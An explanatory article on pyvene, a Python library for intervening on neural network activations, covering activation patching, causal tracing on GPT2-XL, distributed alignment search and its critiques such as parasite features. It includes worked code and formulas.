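# pyvene: a software library for intervening on the internals of neural networks

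## What is pyvene, and what problem was it built to solve?

pyvene is an open-source Python library for reading and changing the internal state of a neural network while the network runs. It works with PyTorch, a widely used framework for building such networks, and its main purpose is interpretability research, the attempt to work out how trained models arrive at their outputs. The basic experiment is simple to describe. A researcher replaces some of the numbers inside a model partway through a computation, lets the rest of the computation run as usual, and looks at what happens to the output. Researchers call such a deliberate change an intervention. The name pyvene is a squashed form of "PyTorch model intervention", according to pyvene's *Who are we?*, a page that the developers wrote about themselves. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, introduced the library to other researchers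 and set out why they thought the field needed it.

### What goes on inside the model

Wu and colleagues build most of their examples on the unfinished sentence "The capital of Spain is". A language model such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, starts by cutting the text into tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. Here every word is one token, so there are five, each with its own position. Programmers count from zero, which puts "Spain" at position 3 even though it is the fourth word. (Comments in the published code call it the third token. Anyone who copies that code should know that it acts on the country's name and not on "of".)

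The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that transform them. In the version of GPT-2 that the library's tutorial uses, each vector has 768 numbers. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. Unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with the input, so a sentence about Italy produces different activations from a sentence about Spain.

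GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each of its layers has two parts. The attention part moves information from one position to another, and the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, write the effect of a layer as a sum. In slightly simpler notation than theirs:

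h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) stands for the vectors after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) for what attention adds in that layer, and m(ℓ) for what the MLP adds. The vector at any position is the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added to it so far. This running total is called the residual stream. It is a "stream" because, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. If someone intervenes on the vectors at layer 3, the change stays in the total and every later layer receives it, unless one of them cancels it out.

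To access these numbers, a programmer attaches a function called a hook to some part of a PyTorch model. PyTorch calls the hook each time that part has computed its output, and passes it both the input and the output. If the hook returns nothing, the run continues unchanged. If it returns a new value, PyTorch uses that value in place of the original output, as *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* documents for hooks that cover every part of a model at once. pyvene uses "getter" hooks to save activations and "setter" hooks to change them.

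### Why change an activation when one could just read it?

Suppose a researcher wants to know where GPT-2 stores which country a sentence is about. They need two inputs, which *Introduction to pyvene* (Wu, 2024), the library's official tutorial, calls the base, the input one intervenes on, and the source, which supplies the replacement. The base could be "The capital of Spain is" and the source "The capital of Italy is". The researcher first runs the source and saves the residual-stream vector at "Italy" after, say, layer 8. They then run the base and swap in the saved vector at the same layer and position, while everything else in that run still comes from the sentence about Spain.

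If the model would normally continue with "Madrid" and now continues with "Rome", the copied vector carried information about the country, and the later layers used it to pick the capital. If the answer is still "Madrid", attention may already have moved the country's identity to the last word, where the model makes its prediction, or the model may store it in more than one place. This kind of swap is an interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching.

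Some swaps are uninformative. The two sentences differ in one word, and GPT-2's attention at each position covers only that position and earlier ones, so the vectors at "The", "capital" and "of" are identical in both runs and exchanging them does nothing. Exchanging the country's vector before the first layer has the same effect as changing the country in the sentence. Exchanging the vector at "is" after the last layer just copies over the answer from the source run. The interesting swaps lie between these extremes. By repeating the swap at each layer and position, a researcher gets a rough map of where the country's identity matters and how far into the model it continues to matter.

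To compare swaps, one needs a number. Barez and colleagues define the effect of replacing an activation as

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the replacement)

where M is any score that one can compute from the output. For the Spain example a natural choice is the model's score for "Madrid" minus its score for "Rome". A large positive effect means that the swap pushed the model away from Madrid and towards Rome. An effect near zero means that it made no difference to this particular score.

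Intervening on activations is more work than reading them, which researchers typically do with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property of the input, such as the country, from the activations alone. A high score means that the activations contain this information. But as Barez and colleagues point out, it doesn't mean that the model uses the information, which may be left over from earlier processing, with nothing downstream that depends on it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern in terms of causal inference. A probe establishes a correlation. If activations at some layer predict what a model will do, they may cause it, or something in an earlier layer may cause both. Changing the activations can distinguish between these explanations, while more observation of the same kind can't.

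Wu and colleagues ran a small experiment comparing probes with interventions. They gave Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, openings such as "John walked because" and "Sarah walked because", which it correctly continued with "he" or "she" every time. At each layer and position, they trained a linear probe to predict the pronoun's gender, and it scored 100% almost everywhere. At the same places, they also trained an intervention to flip the pronoun by swapping the activation vector's component along a single direction between a sentence with a male name and one with a female name. The intervention worked at fewer places, so a perfect probe score was a poor guide to where a swap would have an effect. The failures don't quite prove that the model doesn't use gender information at the other places, since that information might lie along several directions or be stored in more than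 one place.

Joshi and colleagues argue that a successful intervention supports only a claim about how a particular edit changes a particular measure, on average, over the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to different prompts. One swap between Spain and Italy is therefore weak evidence. Getting the same result for most of several dozen country pairs would be much stronger evidence, but only about sentences of that form.

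### The kinds of research it was meant to serve

By early 2024, many groups were changing neural networks' activations for different purposes, and Wu and colleagues wanted one library to cover them all. In robustness work, researchers inject noise into a network to test it or to train it to cope. Model editing aims to correct something a model has stored, such as a wrong fact, and interventions help researchers find where it is stored before they alter the weights. Steering means pushing a model's behaviour in some direction while it generates text. The pyvene paper's opening example steers TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, by adding the vector for "happy" or "sad", multiplied by 0.3, to the MLP output of every layer at every generation step.

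The other uses on their list are closer to the Spain and Italy experiment. Circuit finding is the search for a small set of components and connections that is enough for a given task. Knowledge tracing follows a fact through the layers as the model recalls it. In causal abstraction, a theory several of the pyvene authors had helped develop, researchers test whether a simple algorithm is an accurate higher-level description of what a network does.

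### What was wrong with the existing tools

In March 2024, pyvene's developers wrote that much of the available code was specific to the project behind one paper, and that other people found it hard to extend, maintain or share. One of their two examples was their own code for a 2023 paper on matching an algorithm's variables to a network's activations, which Geiger, Wu, Potts and Goodman had written with Thomas Icard. I think this makes their criticism more believable than if they had cited only other people's work.

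Wu and colleagues also criticized the general-purpose toolkits because most focused on one intervention at a time, such as switching off a few neurons during a single run. Nested experiments are harder, such as altering the Italy run with an activation from a third sentence and then copying an activation from the altered run into the Spain run. Wu and colleagues granted that four existing tools (BauKit, graphpatch, nnsight and OpenAI's Transformer Debugger) could exchange activations across several runs, but said that doing so took "sophisticated knowledge and heavy implementations".

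This part of the complaint was therefore about effort, not about what was possible. As their main evidence, Wu and colleagues reproduced the central result of a well-known 2022 paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues in about 20 lines of pyvene code. That paper had traced where GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. The code is short, but the line count leaves out the library underneath, and Wu and colleagues did not write the same experiment in a rival tool for comparison.

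Wu and colleagues also objected that many tools supported only transformers. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time, use the same component at every step, and PyTorch calls a hook every time that component runs. An ordinary hook doesn't track which step it is on, so a researcher who wants to change only step 3 changes every step. Wu and colleagues wrote that every previous hook-based library failed on recurrent models for this reason. "Failed" is perhaps a little strong, since a determined programmer could add step tracking by hand, but few people want to write that code again for each project. pyvene tracks the step for each hook and intervenes only at the chosen one.

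pyvene addressed the rest of the complaint by having researchers describe an intervention as a set of settings, which they can save and share, instead of writing it as a program. Other tools have advanced since then. By November 2025, for instance, *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025), which is built on nnsight, offered a common interface to more than 50 transformer variants.

### Authors, licence and releases

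The 2024 paper has eight authors. Seven of them gave Stanford University as their affiliation: Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Potts, Christopher Manning, Noah Goodman, Zheng Wang, Jing Huang and Aryaman Arora. Atticus Geiger, the second author, gave the Pr(Ai)²R Group. The name stands for Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research, according to Open Philanthropy's grant notice, *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group interpretability work*. The funder recommended $737,000 over two years for research, course materials and a mentorship programme under Geiger's lead. Geiger, the group's principal investigator, completed a doctorate in linguistics at Stanford in 2023.

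The code repository dates from 6 February 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects. It carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the code, including commercially, if they keep the licence and copyright notices. The first installable package came almost a year later on the Python Package Index (PyPI), from which most Python programmers install their libraries. PyPI's *recent updates for pyvene* lists version 0.0.1 on 11 January 2024 and five more versions within the next two days. Version 0.0.7, on 1 February, brought what Stanford NLP's *Releases* describes as major changes to the programming interface, so older code may need rewriting.

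The paper followed in March 2024, and the library was presented in June as a system demonstration at NAACL, the conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics, in Mexico City. New versions came out at widening intervals for about another year, and the most recent is 0.1.8, from 26 May 2025. The last change to the repository that Ecosyste.ms recorded was on 1 September 2025. In November 2026 the project's PyPI page still listed 0.1.8 as the current version and described pyvene as "under active development". Anyone who installs the package from PyPI therefore gets the code of May 2025, and has to copy the repository to get later changes.

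## How does pyvene specify and run an intervention?

In pyvene, a researcher describes an intervention in an `IntervenableConfig` object. `IntervenableModel` then combines this description with an existing PyTorch model and attaches the hooks that save and overwrite activations. To run the intervention, the researcher calls the wrapped model much as they would call the original.

### Writing the description

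The user describes an intervention in a Python dictionary of named settings, or in a list of dictionaries if the experiment intervenes in several places. `layer` is the layer's number, counting from zero. `component` is the part of the layer, for example `mlp_output` for what the MLP adds to the residual stream, or `block_output` for the residual stream after the whole layer. `intervention_type` is the operation, such as replacing the activation or setting it to zero.

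Every setting has a default, so a researcher who specifies nothing gets a swap of the residual stream after layer 0, as the signature in Stanford NLP's *pyvene.models.configuration_intervenable_model.IntervenableConfig* shows. Wu relies on this in the tutorial, where one description contains only the type "zero" and therefore acts on the first layer. The defaults are handy in a demonstration, but someone who forgets to set `layer` may get a plausible result from the wrong layer.

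Short names such as `mlp_output` work only for models that have a lookup table in pyvene. For any other model, users can give the module's path in the PyTorch code, such as `h[0].mlp.output`, or write the table themselves. Stanford NLP's claim on PyPI that interventions work "out-of-the-box on any PyTorch model" is therefore true of paths but not of short names. The table Wu wrote for T5, a Google language model, mistakenly maps `attention_input` to the attention output, so code that used this name would act on the wrong activation.

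The `unit` setting determines what a location refers to, usually a token position (`pos`). The attention part of each layer has several heads that work in parallel (12 in this GPT-2), so `h` selects a head and `h.pos` selects a position within a head. According to Stanford NLP's *pyvene.models.modeling_utils.gather_neurons*, single dimensions are another unit, but the function supports only `pos`, `h` and `h.pos`. Researchers use `subspaces` to select individual numbers instead. Wu combines `unit` and `subspaces` to read the first coordinate of what head 3 computes at position 3 in layer 8.

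The researcher supplies the positions and coordinates when calling the model, as `unit_locations` and `subspaces`, rather than in the description. The same description therefore works for many sentences, even when the country appears at different positions.

### One swap, step by step

The following code swaps three numbers between the Spain and Italy sentences. It follows the current tutorial, except that it uses different variable names and adds one argument to return the unmodified output as well.

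```python
import pyvene as pv

_, tok, net = pv.create_gpt2()

swap = pv.IntervenableConfig({
    "component": "mlp_output",
    "layer": 0,
    "intervention_type": pv.VanillaIntervention,
})
wrapped = pv.IntervenableModel(swap, model=net)

spain = tok("The capital of Spain is", return_tensors="pt")
italy = tok("The capital of Italy is", return_tensors="pt")

original, changed = wrapped(
    spain,                                # base
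    [italy],                              # source
    unit_locations={"sources->base": 3},  # the fourth token
    subspaces=[10, 11, 12],
    output_original_output=True,
)
```

pyvene runs the Italy sentence with a getter hook on the MLP of layer 0. The MLP produces five vectors of 768 numbers, one for each token, and the hook saves the one at position 3, "Italy". Next comes the Spain sentence, with a setter hook on the same MLP. When the MLP has computed its output, the hook takes the vector at "Spain", overwrites coordinates 10, 11 and 12 with the saved values and passes the result on. If b is the base vector, s the source vector and b′ the new one, then

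b′ⱼ = sⱼ for j = 10, 11, 12, and b′ⱼ = bⱼ for the other 765 coordinates.

The MLP's output for the whole sentence has 3,840 numbers, and the hook has changed three of them. GPT-2 adds the edited output to the residual stream and runs the remaining layers as usual. At first only the position of "Spain" differs from a normal run. From the next layer on, attention can carry the difference to "is", where the model predicts the next word.

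Both `original` and `changed` contain GPT-2's final vectors, because the helper `create_gpt2` loads the model without its last step. The helper `embed_to_distrib` turns these vectors into next-word probabilities. If the researcher leaves out `output_original_output=True`, `original` is empty and there is nothing to compare `changed` with.

Wu chose coordinates 10 to 12 of GPT-2's first MLP to show the syntax, and gives no result. There is no reason to think GPT-2 stores a country's identity there. Without the `subspaces` line, the same code swaps all 768 numbers, which would be a more sensible first experiment.

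### Replacing, adding, reading

Besides the swap, pyvene has other built-in operations. The table lists the main fixed ones, which have no learned parameters, from Stanford NLP's *pyvene.models.interventions*. As before, b is the activation in the base run and s is the value the researcher brings in, either from a source run or as a constant.

| Type | New activation | Typical purpose |
|---|---|---|
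| `VanillaIntervention` | s | test what information an activation carries |
| `ZeroIntervention` | 0 | switch a component off |
| `AdditionIntervention` | b + s | steer a model, or disturb it |
| `SubtractionIntervention` | b − s | push away from a direction |
| `NoiseIntervention` | b + random noise | damage the information in b |
| `CollectIntervention` | b, unchanged | save activations, for example to train a probe |

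Zero ablation, which sets an activation to zero, is the crudest test of whether a component matters. It doesn't require a second input sentence. But the component may never produce zero in normal use, so a bad answer may only mean that the later layers received an unusual value. Swapping in the activation from a second sentence avoids much of this problem because the new value comes from real text.

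`CollectIntervention` collects activations without changing them, and is useful mainly because it can be combined with the other types. Wu and colleagues put a swap at layer 8 and a collector at layer 10, so that a researcher can train a probe on the altered model's activations. The researcher can then test whether a change persists through the next two layers, as well as whether it reaches the output.

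For anything else, researchers can write their own operation, either as a small class or as an ordinary function of b and s. Wu zeroes the same MLP output with the built-in method and with a one-line function and gets matching results. Another custom operation acts on a Backpack language model, which represents each word by several "sense" vectors. Wu multiplies one sense vector of "nurse" by 0, 0.7 or 1 in "When the nurse walked into the room," and plots the nine most likely next words each time. The aim, which comes from the original Backpack paper, is to reduce gender bias by scaling down the sense that carries it. Wu also uses a function in ResNet-18, an image classifier, to replace the lower right quarter of an early 56-by-56 grid of activations with values from a noisy copy of the picture.

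The remaining types on the list are mostly trainable ones, including those that rotate an activation vector before they swap part of it.

The tutorial is the better place to copy these examples from, because the code in the published paper has small errors. For instance, the paper's addition example defines a description called `noising_config` but then passes the model a different variable, `config`.

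### Several sources: the "language of Italy"

Some experiments need activations from more than one other sentence. Suppose a researcher wants GPT-2 to treat "The capital of Spain is" as if it were about the language of Italy. Neither of their two source sentences, "The language of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is", mentions both language and Italy.

In parallel mode, which is the default, pyvene runs each source separately and makes all the changes in a single run of the base. For example, Wu and colleagues take the residual stream after layer 3 at "language" in the first source and at "Italy" in the second. They use these vectors to replace the ones at "capital" and "Spain" in the base.

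In serial mode, pyvene uses the first source to alter the model's run on the second, then uses that altered run to intervene on the base. Here Wu and colleagues copy the vector at "language" into the Italy sentence after layer 3. They then take the vector at that sentence's last word, "is", after layer 10 and copy it into the base. According to pyvene's developers, most toolkits made nested experiments like this one hard.

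The pyvene paper calls "language" the second token when explaining the parallel example, but the first token when explaining the serial one. The number in the code is 1 in both examples.

In Wu's tutorial, the two modes give nearly the same list of most likely next words. "the", "a" and "not" come first, and "Italian" is fourth, with a probability of 3.4% in parallel mode and 3.6% in serial mode. This is consistent with GPT-2 combining "language" with "Italy", but it is weak evidence because the tutorial shows no unmodified run for comparison. A better test would also measure the probability of "Italian" in the unmodified Spain sentence and after each swap alone. If swapping in "Italy" alone raised it to 3%, then "language" contributed little. In serial mode, the vector copied after layer 10 passes through only one more of GPT-2's 12 layers, so most of the prediction was probably already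 formed in the altered Italy run.

Different sources can also fill different parts of one vector. In another example, Wu takes the first 128 coordinates at a position from a sentence about Italy and the next 128 from one about China. A researcher would do this to test whether two blocks of coordinates carry separate pieces of information.

Because descriptions are ordinary Python lists, a short function can build long ones. Wu uses such a function for path patching, which isolates the direct route from one component to the output. For example, the researcher swaps the output of an attention head in layer 4 and resets every later attention and MLP output to its value in the unmodified run. Any remaining effect must have travelled directly along the residual stream. For GPT-2, this takes 16 simultaneous interventions (one swap and 15 resets), and the function that lists them is about 20 lines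 long.

### Recurrent networks and generated text

In a transformer that reads a sentence once, each component runs once, so "layer 3, position 2" identifies a single activation. A recurrent network calls the same module at every step, so an ordinary hook that sets the activation to zero would erase the network's memory at every step.

pyvene's step-counting hooks avoid this. The researcher sets `unit` to `t`, for time, and gives the number of the step as the location. The steps in the two runs don't have to match: the location `(6, 3)` links step 6 of the source to step 3 of the base. Wu and colleagues demonstrate this on a GRU, a common type of recurrent network, with random numbers as input. Their example uses `ZeroIntervention`, though, which makes the source irrelevant and simply blanks step 3. Someone who wants to copy the activation needs `VanillaIntervention`.

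A similar problem arises when a transformer generates text, because the model runs all its layers again for each new token and the hooks fire each time. Wu and colleagues write that pyvene can intervene at any position in the prompt or at any chosen generation step. The wrapped model's `generate` function does this and returns both the normal and the altered text.

Wu's tutorial has two versions of the "happy" steering experiment on TinyStories-33M. The first, taken from the paper, adds the same word vector in every layer. The second uses the word "Happy" as a source input, and each layer receives a tenth of its own MLP's output for that word. In both resulting stories, a girl called Lucy has a fright (a mean man claims her balloon in one, a dog barks in the other), and the story ends well. Readers can't tell from these examples how much effect the steering had, because small models trained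 on children's stories produce many stories like these without steering, and the tutorial doesn't print the unsteered story.

### What a saved intervention contains

`save` writes an intervention to disk or uploads it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and `load` attaches it to a fresh copy of the model. Wu tries this on Llama-2-7B-chat with inference-time intervention, a 2023 method by Kenneth Li and colleagues that adds fixed vectors to attention outputs to make a model's answers more truthful. Asked "What's a cure for insomnia that always works?", the unmodified model begins with a general description of insomnia, while the altered model begins by answering that no single cure works for everyone. After Wu uploads the intervention and loads it again, the answer begins the same way as the altered model's did before. The download is about 0.14 megabytes and leaves out Llama-2's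 seven billion weights, which the recipient has to get separately.

It also leaves out the source sentences. Wu points out that anyone repeating a swap needs these, and suggests uploading them as a separate dataset. The positions and coordinates are missing too, because the researcher supplies them only when calling the model. One configuration file on Hugging Face describes two trainable interventions, in layers 0 and 2, each working with 128 dimensions of a 768-number vector, but it doesn't name the model. Many models have vectors of that length, so a stranger couldn't rerun the experiment from this file alone. It would help if researchers who share an intervention also shared the script that calls it.

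Custom functions are less portable than the built-in types. According to Wu's tutorial, saving and loading are guaranteed only for the built-in types, which is a reason to use one when it will do.

### Tracing a fact through GPT2-XL

The most demanding fixed experiment in the pyvene paper reproduces a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues that used a method called causal tracing. Arora (2023), in *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, gives the full version with intermediate results. The test sentence is "The Space Needle is in downtown", and GPT2-XL assigns a probability of 97.6% to "Seattle" as the continuation.

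Arora first corrupts the model's representation of the sentence's subject. GPT2-XL splits "Needle" into two tokens, so the subject takes up the first four of seven positions. Arora adds random noise to the vectors at these four positions before they enter layer 0. Following Meng and colleagues, the noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's word vectors. The model still predicts a city, but the probability of "Seattle" falls to 2.6%, slightly below those of "Los" and "San", presumably the beginnings of Los Angeles and San Francisco or San Diego.

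Arora then repairs one spot at a time, copying the activation at one layer and position from a clean run of the same sentence into the damaged run, with the noise still in place. In pyvene's terms, this is an interchange intervention with the same text as base and source, combined with a noise intervention in the same description. If the answer "Seattle" recovers, the copied activation carried enough of the missing information to restore it.

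Arora does this for three components (the residual stream, the MLP and the attention output) at each of 48 layers and 7 positions, for a total of 1,008 settings. Each residual stream setting restores a single layer, while each MLP or attention setting restores a window of ten neighbouring layers, or fewer at either end of the model. A bright spot at layer 20 on the MLP map therefore means that restoring MLPs 15 to 24 together recovered the answer, but restoring MLP 20 alone might not have.

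The resulting maps show the two regions that Meng and colleagues had reported, an early one around the end of the subject and a late one at the last word of the prompt. Wu and colleagues say they "fully" reproduced the original figure, but they give no numerical comparison, so readers have to judge the match by eye. Arora uses the same random noise in every setting, which makes the settings easy to compare but doesn't show how much the maps would change with different noise.

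The claim of "about 20 lines of code" also needs a small correction, because the code doesn't run as printed in the paper. The function that builds the description returns one value, but the main loop expects two. The fix is simple, and Arora's notebook avoids the problem by counting the restored components separately.

The reproduction is good evidence that pyvene can express a large published experiment that combines noise with swaps at many locations. It provides no new evidence that GPT2-XL stores facts in those locations, because it repeats one example from the original study with the same model and method.

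## How does pyvene carry out distributed alignment search, and what can the results show?

Causal tracing copies whole activation vectors, so it can show roughly where GPT2-XL recalls a fact, but not which part of a vector is responsible or what that part represents. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu, Potts, Icard and Goodman introduced in 2023, tests more specific claims. The researcher writes a small algorithm that the network might be following, picks one of the algorithm's variables, and uses gradient descent to search for directions in an activation vector that play the role of that variable.

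### An algorithm to compare the network with

Two-digit addition is a convenient example. Schoolchildren learn to add 27 and 64 by adding the ones digits (7 + 4 = 11), writing down 1, and carrying 1 to the tens column, where 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, which gives 91. The carry, C, is 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9, and 0 otherwise.

Now suppose someone replaces the C from 27 + 64 with the C from another sum, 18 + 11, which has nothing to carry. The tens column then gives 8, and the answer becomes 81. This is incorrect, but it is what the algorithm predicts for this intervention. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses these two sums to explain what to look for in a language model. If the model has its own version of C, then copying that part of its activations from the 18 + 11 run into the 27 + 64 run should make the model answer 81 too.

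In causal abstraction, the algorithm counts as an accurate higher-level description of the network if the two agree after every such swap. Real networks rarely manage this, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = (swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer) / (all swaps tested)

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter count for algorithms with several variables, in which a pair of inputs passes only if the answers match for every variable.

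IIA should be compared with a baseline. If both sums have a carry, swapping C should change nothing, so an intervention with no effect on the network passes the test. When half of the test pairs have the same carry, a useless alignment that never changes an answer scores 50%.

### Swapping along a learned direction

pyvene's ordinary swap can replace chosen coordinates of a vector, but this helps only if the carry happens to have coordinates of its own. A network may instead represent it along a slanted direction that involves hundreds of coordinates. DAS learns the direction and swaps only what lies along it:

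b′ = b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

Here b is the base activation, s is the source activation and b′ is the result. The rows of the matrix R are the learned directions. They are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Rb and Rs measure how far b and s extend along these directions. The formula subtracts Rb from Rs and adds the difference to b along the same directions.

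A case with two coordinates and one direction can be worked by hand. Let R = (0.6, 0.8), b = (2, 1) and s = (1, 4).

- Rb = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0
- Rs = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8
- b′ = (2, 1) + 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.08, 2.44)

The new vector b′ has a component along R of 0.6 × 3.08 + 0.8 × 2.44 = 3.8, the same as the source's. Its component along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is −1.0, the same as the base's. An ordinary coordinate swap could not have produced b′, because neither of its coordinates equals the corresponding coordinate of b or s.

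DAS is usually described as rotating the base and source vectors, exchanging their first few coordinates and rotating back. The research notes *What is DAS doing?* show that this gives the same result as removing the base's projection onto the learned subspace and adding the source's. According to the notes, pyvene's code uses the projection method.

### What pyvene trains

Wu's tutorial uses DAS to look for a direction that represents the country, or at least its capital, in GPT-2's residual stream after layer 8. The base and source are again the sentences about Spain and Italy, R has one row of 768 numbers, and pyvene applies the DAS formula at the position of the country's name. The researcher supplies the counterfactual label, "Rome", which is the right answer if the swap changes only the country.

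The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "Rome". PyTorch calculates how a small change in R would affect the loss, and an optimiser adjusts R to reduce it. GPT-2's weights stay frozen. After many such steps on many pairs, the researcher measures IIA on pairs not used in training.

Wu and colleagues describe their version of this code as a single gradient update, but it only calculates the gradient. Anyone who copies it has to add the optimiser, the training loop and the rest of the data. Training on one pair would not be enough, because a direction that produces "Rome" in one sentence may have nothing to do with countries. Sutter and colleagues trained on 400 pairs for a grammar task and 34,400 for addition.

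pyvene has three main classes for this. `RotatedSpaceIntervention` learns a full rotation, which for GPT-2 is a matrix of 768 × 768, or 589,824 numbers. `LowRankRotatedSpaceIntervention` learns only the rows that it will use, so it is much cheaper when the researcher expects a variable to need one or two directions. In both cases the researcher has to choose the number of directions.

`BoundlessRotatedSpaceIntervention` learns that number too. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 (keep the base's value) and 1 (take the source's). Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, write the weight of coordinate i, in slightly different notation, as

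weight(i) = σ((i − c₁)/β) × σ((c₂ − i)/β)

where σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1, c₁ and c₂ are learned boundaries, and β is a temperature that falls during training. Suppose the upper boundary c₂ is at 100. In the code for Stanford NLP's *An Exploration on Voting Mechanisms*, β starts at 50, where the second factor is about 0.55 for coordinate 90 and 0.45 for coordinate 110. The boundary is so blurred that gradient descent can easily move it. By the end β is 0.1, and the same factor is practically 1 and 0. The training code in Stanford NLP's *Boundless DAS* also adds the size of the boundary to the loss, which discourages the method from simply swapping everything.

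Interchange intervention training uses the same kind of swap to make the network behave like the algorithm. The researcher calls `enable_model_gradients()` so that training updates the network's own weights, all 124,439,808 of them in GPT-2. A high IIA afterwards is therefore evidence that the training worked, but little evidence of how the original network solved the task.

### Gender in Pythia-6.9B

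Wu and colleagues compared one-dimensional DAS with a linear probe, using prompts such as "John walked because" with 47 typically male and 10 typically female names. DAS succeeded at fewer sites than the probe, which reached 100% accuracy almost everywhere. They report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of each site only in a figure.

The name's position after the last layer shows particularly clearly how information can be present without being used. The model predicts the pronoun at "because", and no attention remains after the last layer to move information there from the name. Nothing at the name's position can therefore still affect the pronoun, however easily a probe can read the gender from it.

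The probe's task was also rather easy. With only 57 names and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe could probably sort the names into any two groups, even random ones. Training a second probe on shuffled labels would show how much of the 100% was due to gender. DAS is a harder test, since a single direction has to work for many pairs and change what the model writes. But DAS is also trained, and it can find ways to change the output that the model doesn't normally use.

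### Can DAS find something that isn't there?

The objections that follow concern the method. A researcher who programmed the same update in another library would face the same problems.

Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda raised a well-known objection to DAS in 2023. As Sutter and colleagues explain it, DAS can combine a direction that separates the inputs but has no effect on the output with a dormant direction that affects the output but doesn't normally vary. Geiger co-wrote both the conference version of the objection and the reply to it.

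DAS can reach 100% IIA for a variable that the model doesn't have at the site being tested. For example, an activation could have two coordinates, x and y. The x coordinate is −1 for male names and 1 for female names, but the later layers ignore it. They do respond to y, and the model would write "she" if y rose above 0.5 and "he" if it fell below −0.5. In normal text, though, y is always 0, and the model gets the pronoun right by some other route. Swapping either coordinate alone therefore has no effect. But if DAS learns the diagonal direction, R = (0.71, 0.71), then swapping along it from a female name at (1, 0) into a male name at (−1, 0) gives (0, 1), and the model writes "she". The reverse swap gives "he", so IIA is 100%.

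Wu, Geiger and five others replied in 2024 that a swap can be genuine even if part of it falls in a direction that later layers ignore. Suppose the male names are at (−1, −1) and the female names at (1, 1), and the later layers still respond only to y. Gender really does lie along the diagonal here. A diagonal swap also changes x, but this is harmless because the later layers ignore x.

I think both sides have a point. In these toy cases, swapping y alone distinguishes the two situations, because the swap works in the genuine case and fails in the illusion. In a real transformer, it is much harder to tell what the later layers ignore, because there are many of them and they aren't linear.

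Another problem is how flexible to make the alignment. Rotations can find only variables that lie along straight directions, and there is growing evidence that networks also represent some things in curved or otherwise nonlinear ways. A more flexible map could capture these too, but in 2025 Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel showed that if the map can be any invertible nonlinear function, any network can be matched to any algorithm. Researchers would then learn nothing from a perfect IIA, because no network could fail the test. pyvene's DAS classes use rotations, which avoids this extreme, although researchers can write more flexible interventions themselves.

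### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues then asked whether maps only slightly more flexible than rotations are safe. They built and trained their maps with pyvene, freezing the models' weights and using a cross-entropy loss, as in ordinary DAS. Their map rotates the activation, transforms two of the rotated coordinates with a linear map that can stretch them, and then swaps one of the two.

The stretching matters more than it might seem. With it, the update for a single swapped coordinate becomes

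b′ = b + (r · (s − b)) w

where r · w = 1. The intervention reads the difference between source and base along r, and writes it along w. In one-dimensional DAS, r and w are the same direction. Here they can differ, so the intervention can read one property and change another. (*What is DAS doing?* had wondered whether stretching turns the method into an oblique projection, one that moves points at a slant. The formula shows that it does.)

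In the toy activation, suppose the model writes "she" only when y is above 3. The names differ by 2 along x, so a rotation can move y by at most 1, which isn't enough. Stretching removes this limit. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 4), the same swap takes (−1, 0) to (1, 8).

Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature if the intervention reads one property and changes a behaviour that the model itself doesn't connect with that property. They prove that an invertible linear map can produce a perfect match under two fairly mild conditions. One direction must separate the two classes of input, with every input at least D from the midpoint, and a different direction must steer the output once an activation passes a threshold T on either side. Let m be the distance that the swap moves the activation along the steering direction for each unit of difference it reads.

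- A swap within a class must not change the output, so m × spread < gap. Spread is the largest difference between two inputs of the same class along the reading direction, and gap is the smallest distance from any activation to a steering threshold.
- A swap between classes reads a difference of at least 2D and must always push the activation past the threshold, so 2D × m > M + T. M is the furthest that any activation normally lies along the steering direction.

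A suitable m exists whenever gap/spread > (M + T)/2D, so the classes need to form tight, well-separated clusters. These conditions do not require the model to use the property for the behaviour in question.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on an absurd grammar rule, in which "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are". No competent model of English follows this rule, but in Pythia-1B they found swaps of the subject's gender that strongly affected whether the model preferred a singular or a plural verb. This result alone is harmless, since nobody would propose such a rule.

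The result for two-digit addition is more worrying, because the hypothesis that the model uses a carry is sensible and had been proposed by an interpretability benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B solves over 99% of the sums, but earlier researchers had failed to find the carry with rotations. With the stretched map, Sutter and colleagues found an apparent carry variable at layer 20 that passed the usual test with an accuracy of at least 96.6%.

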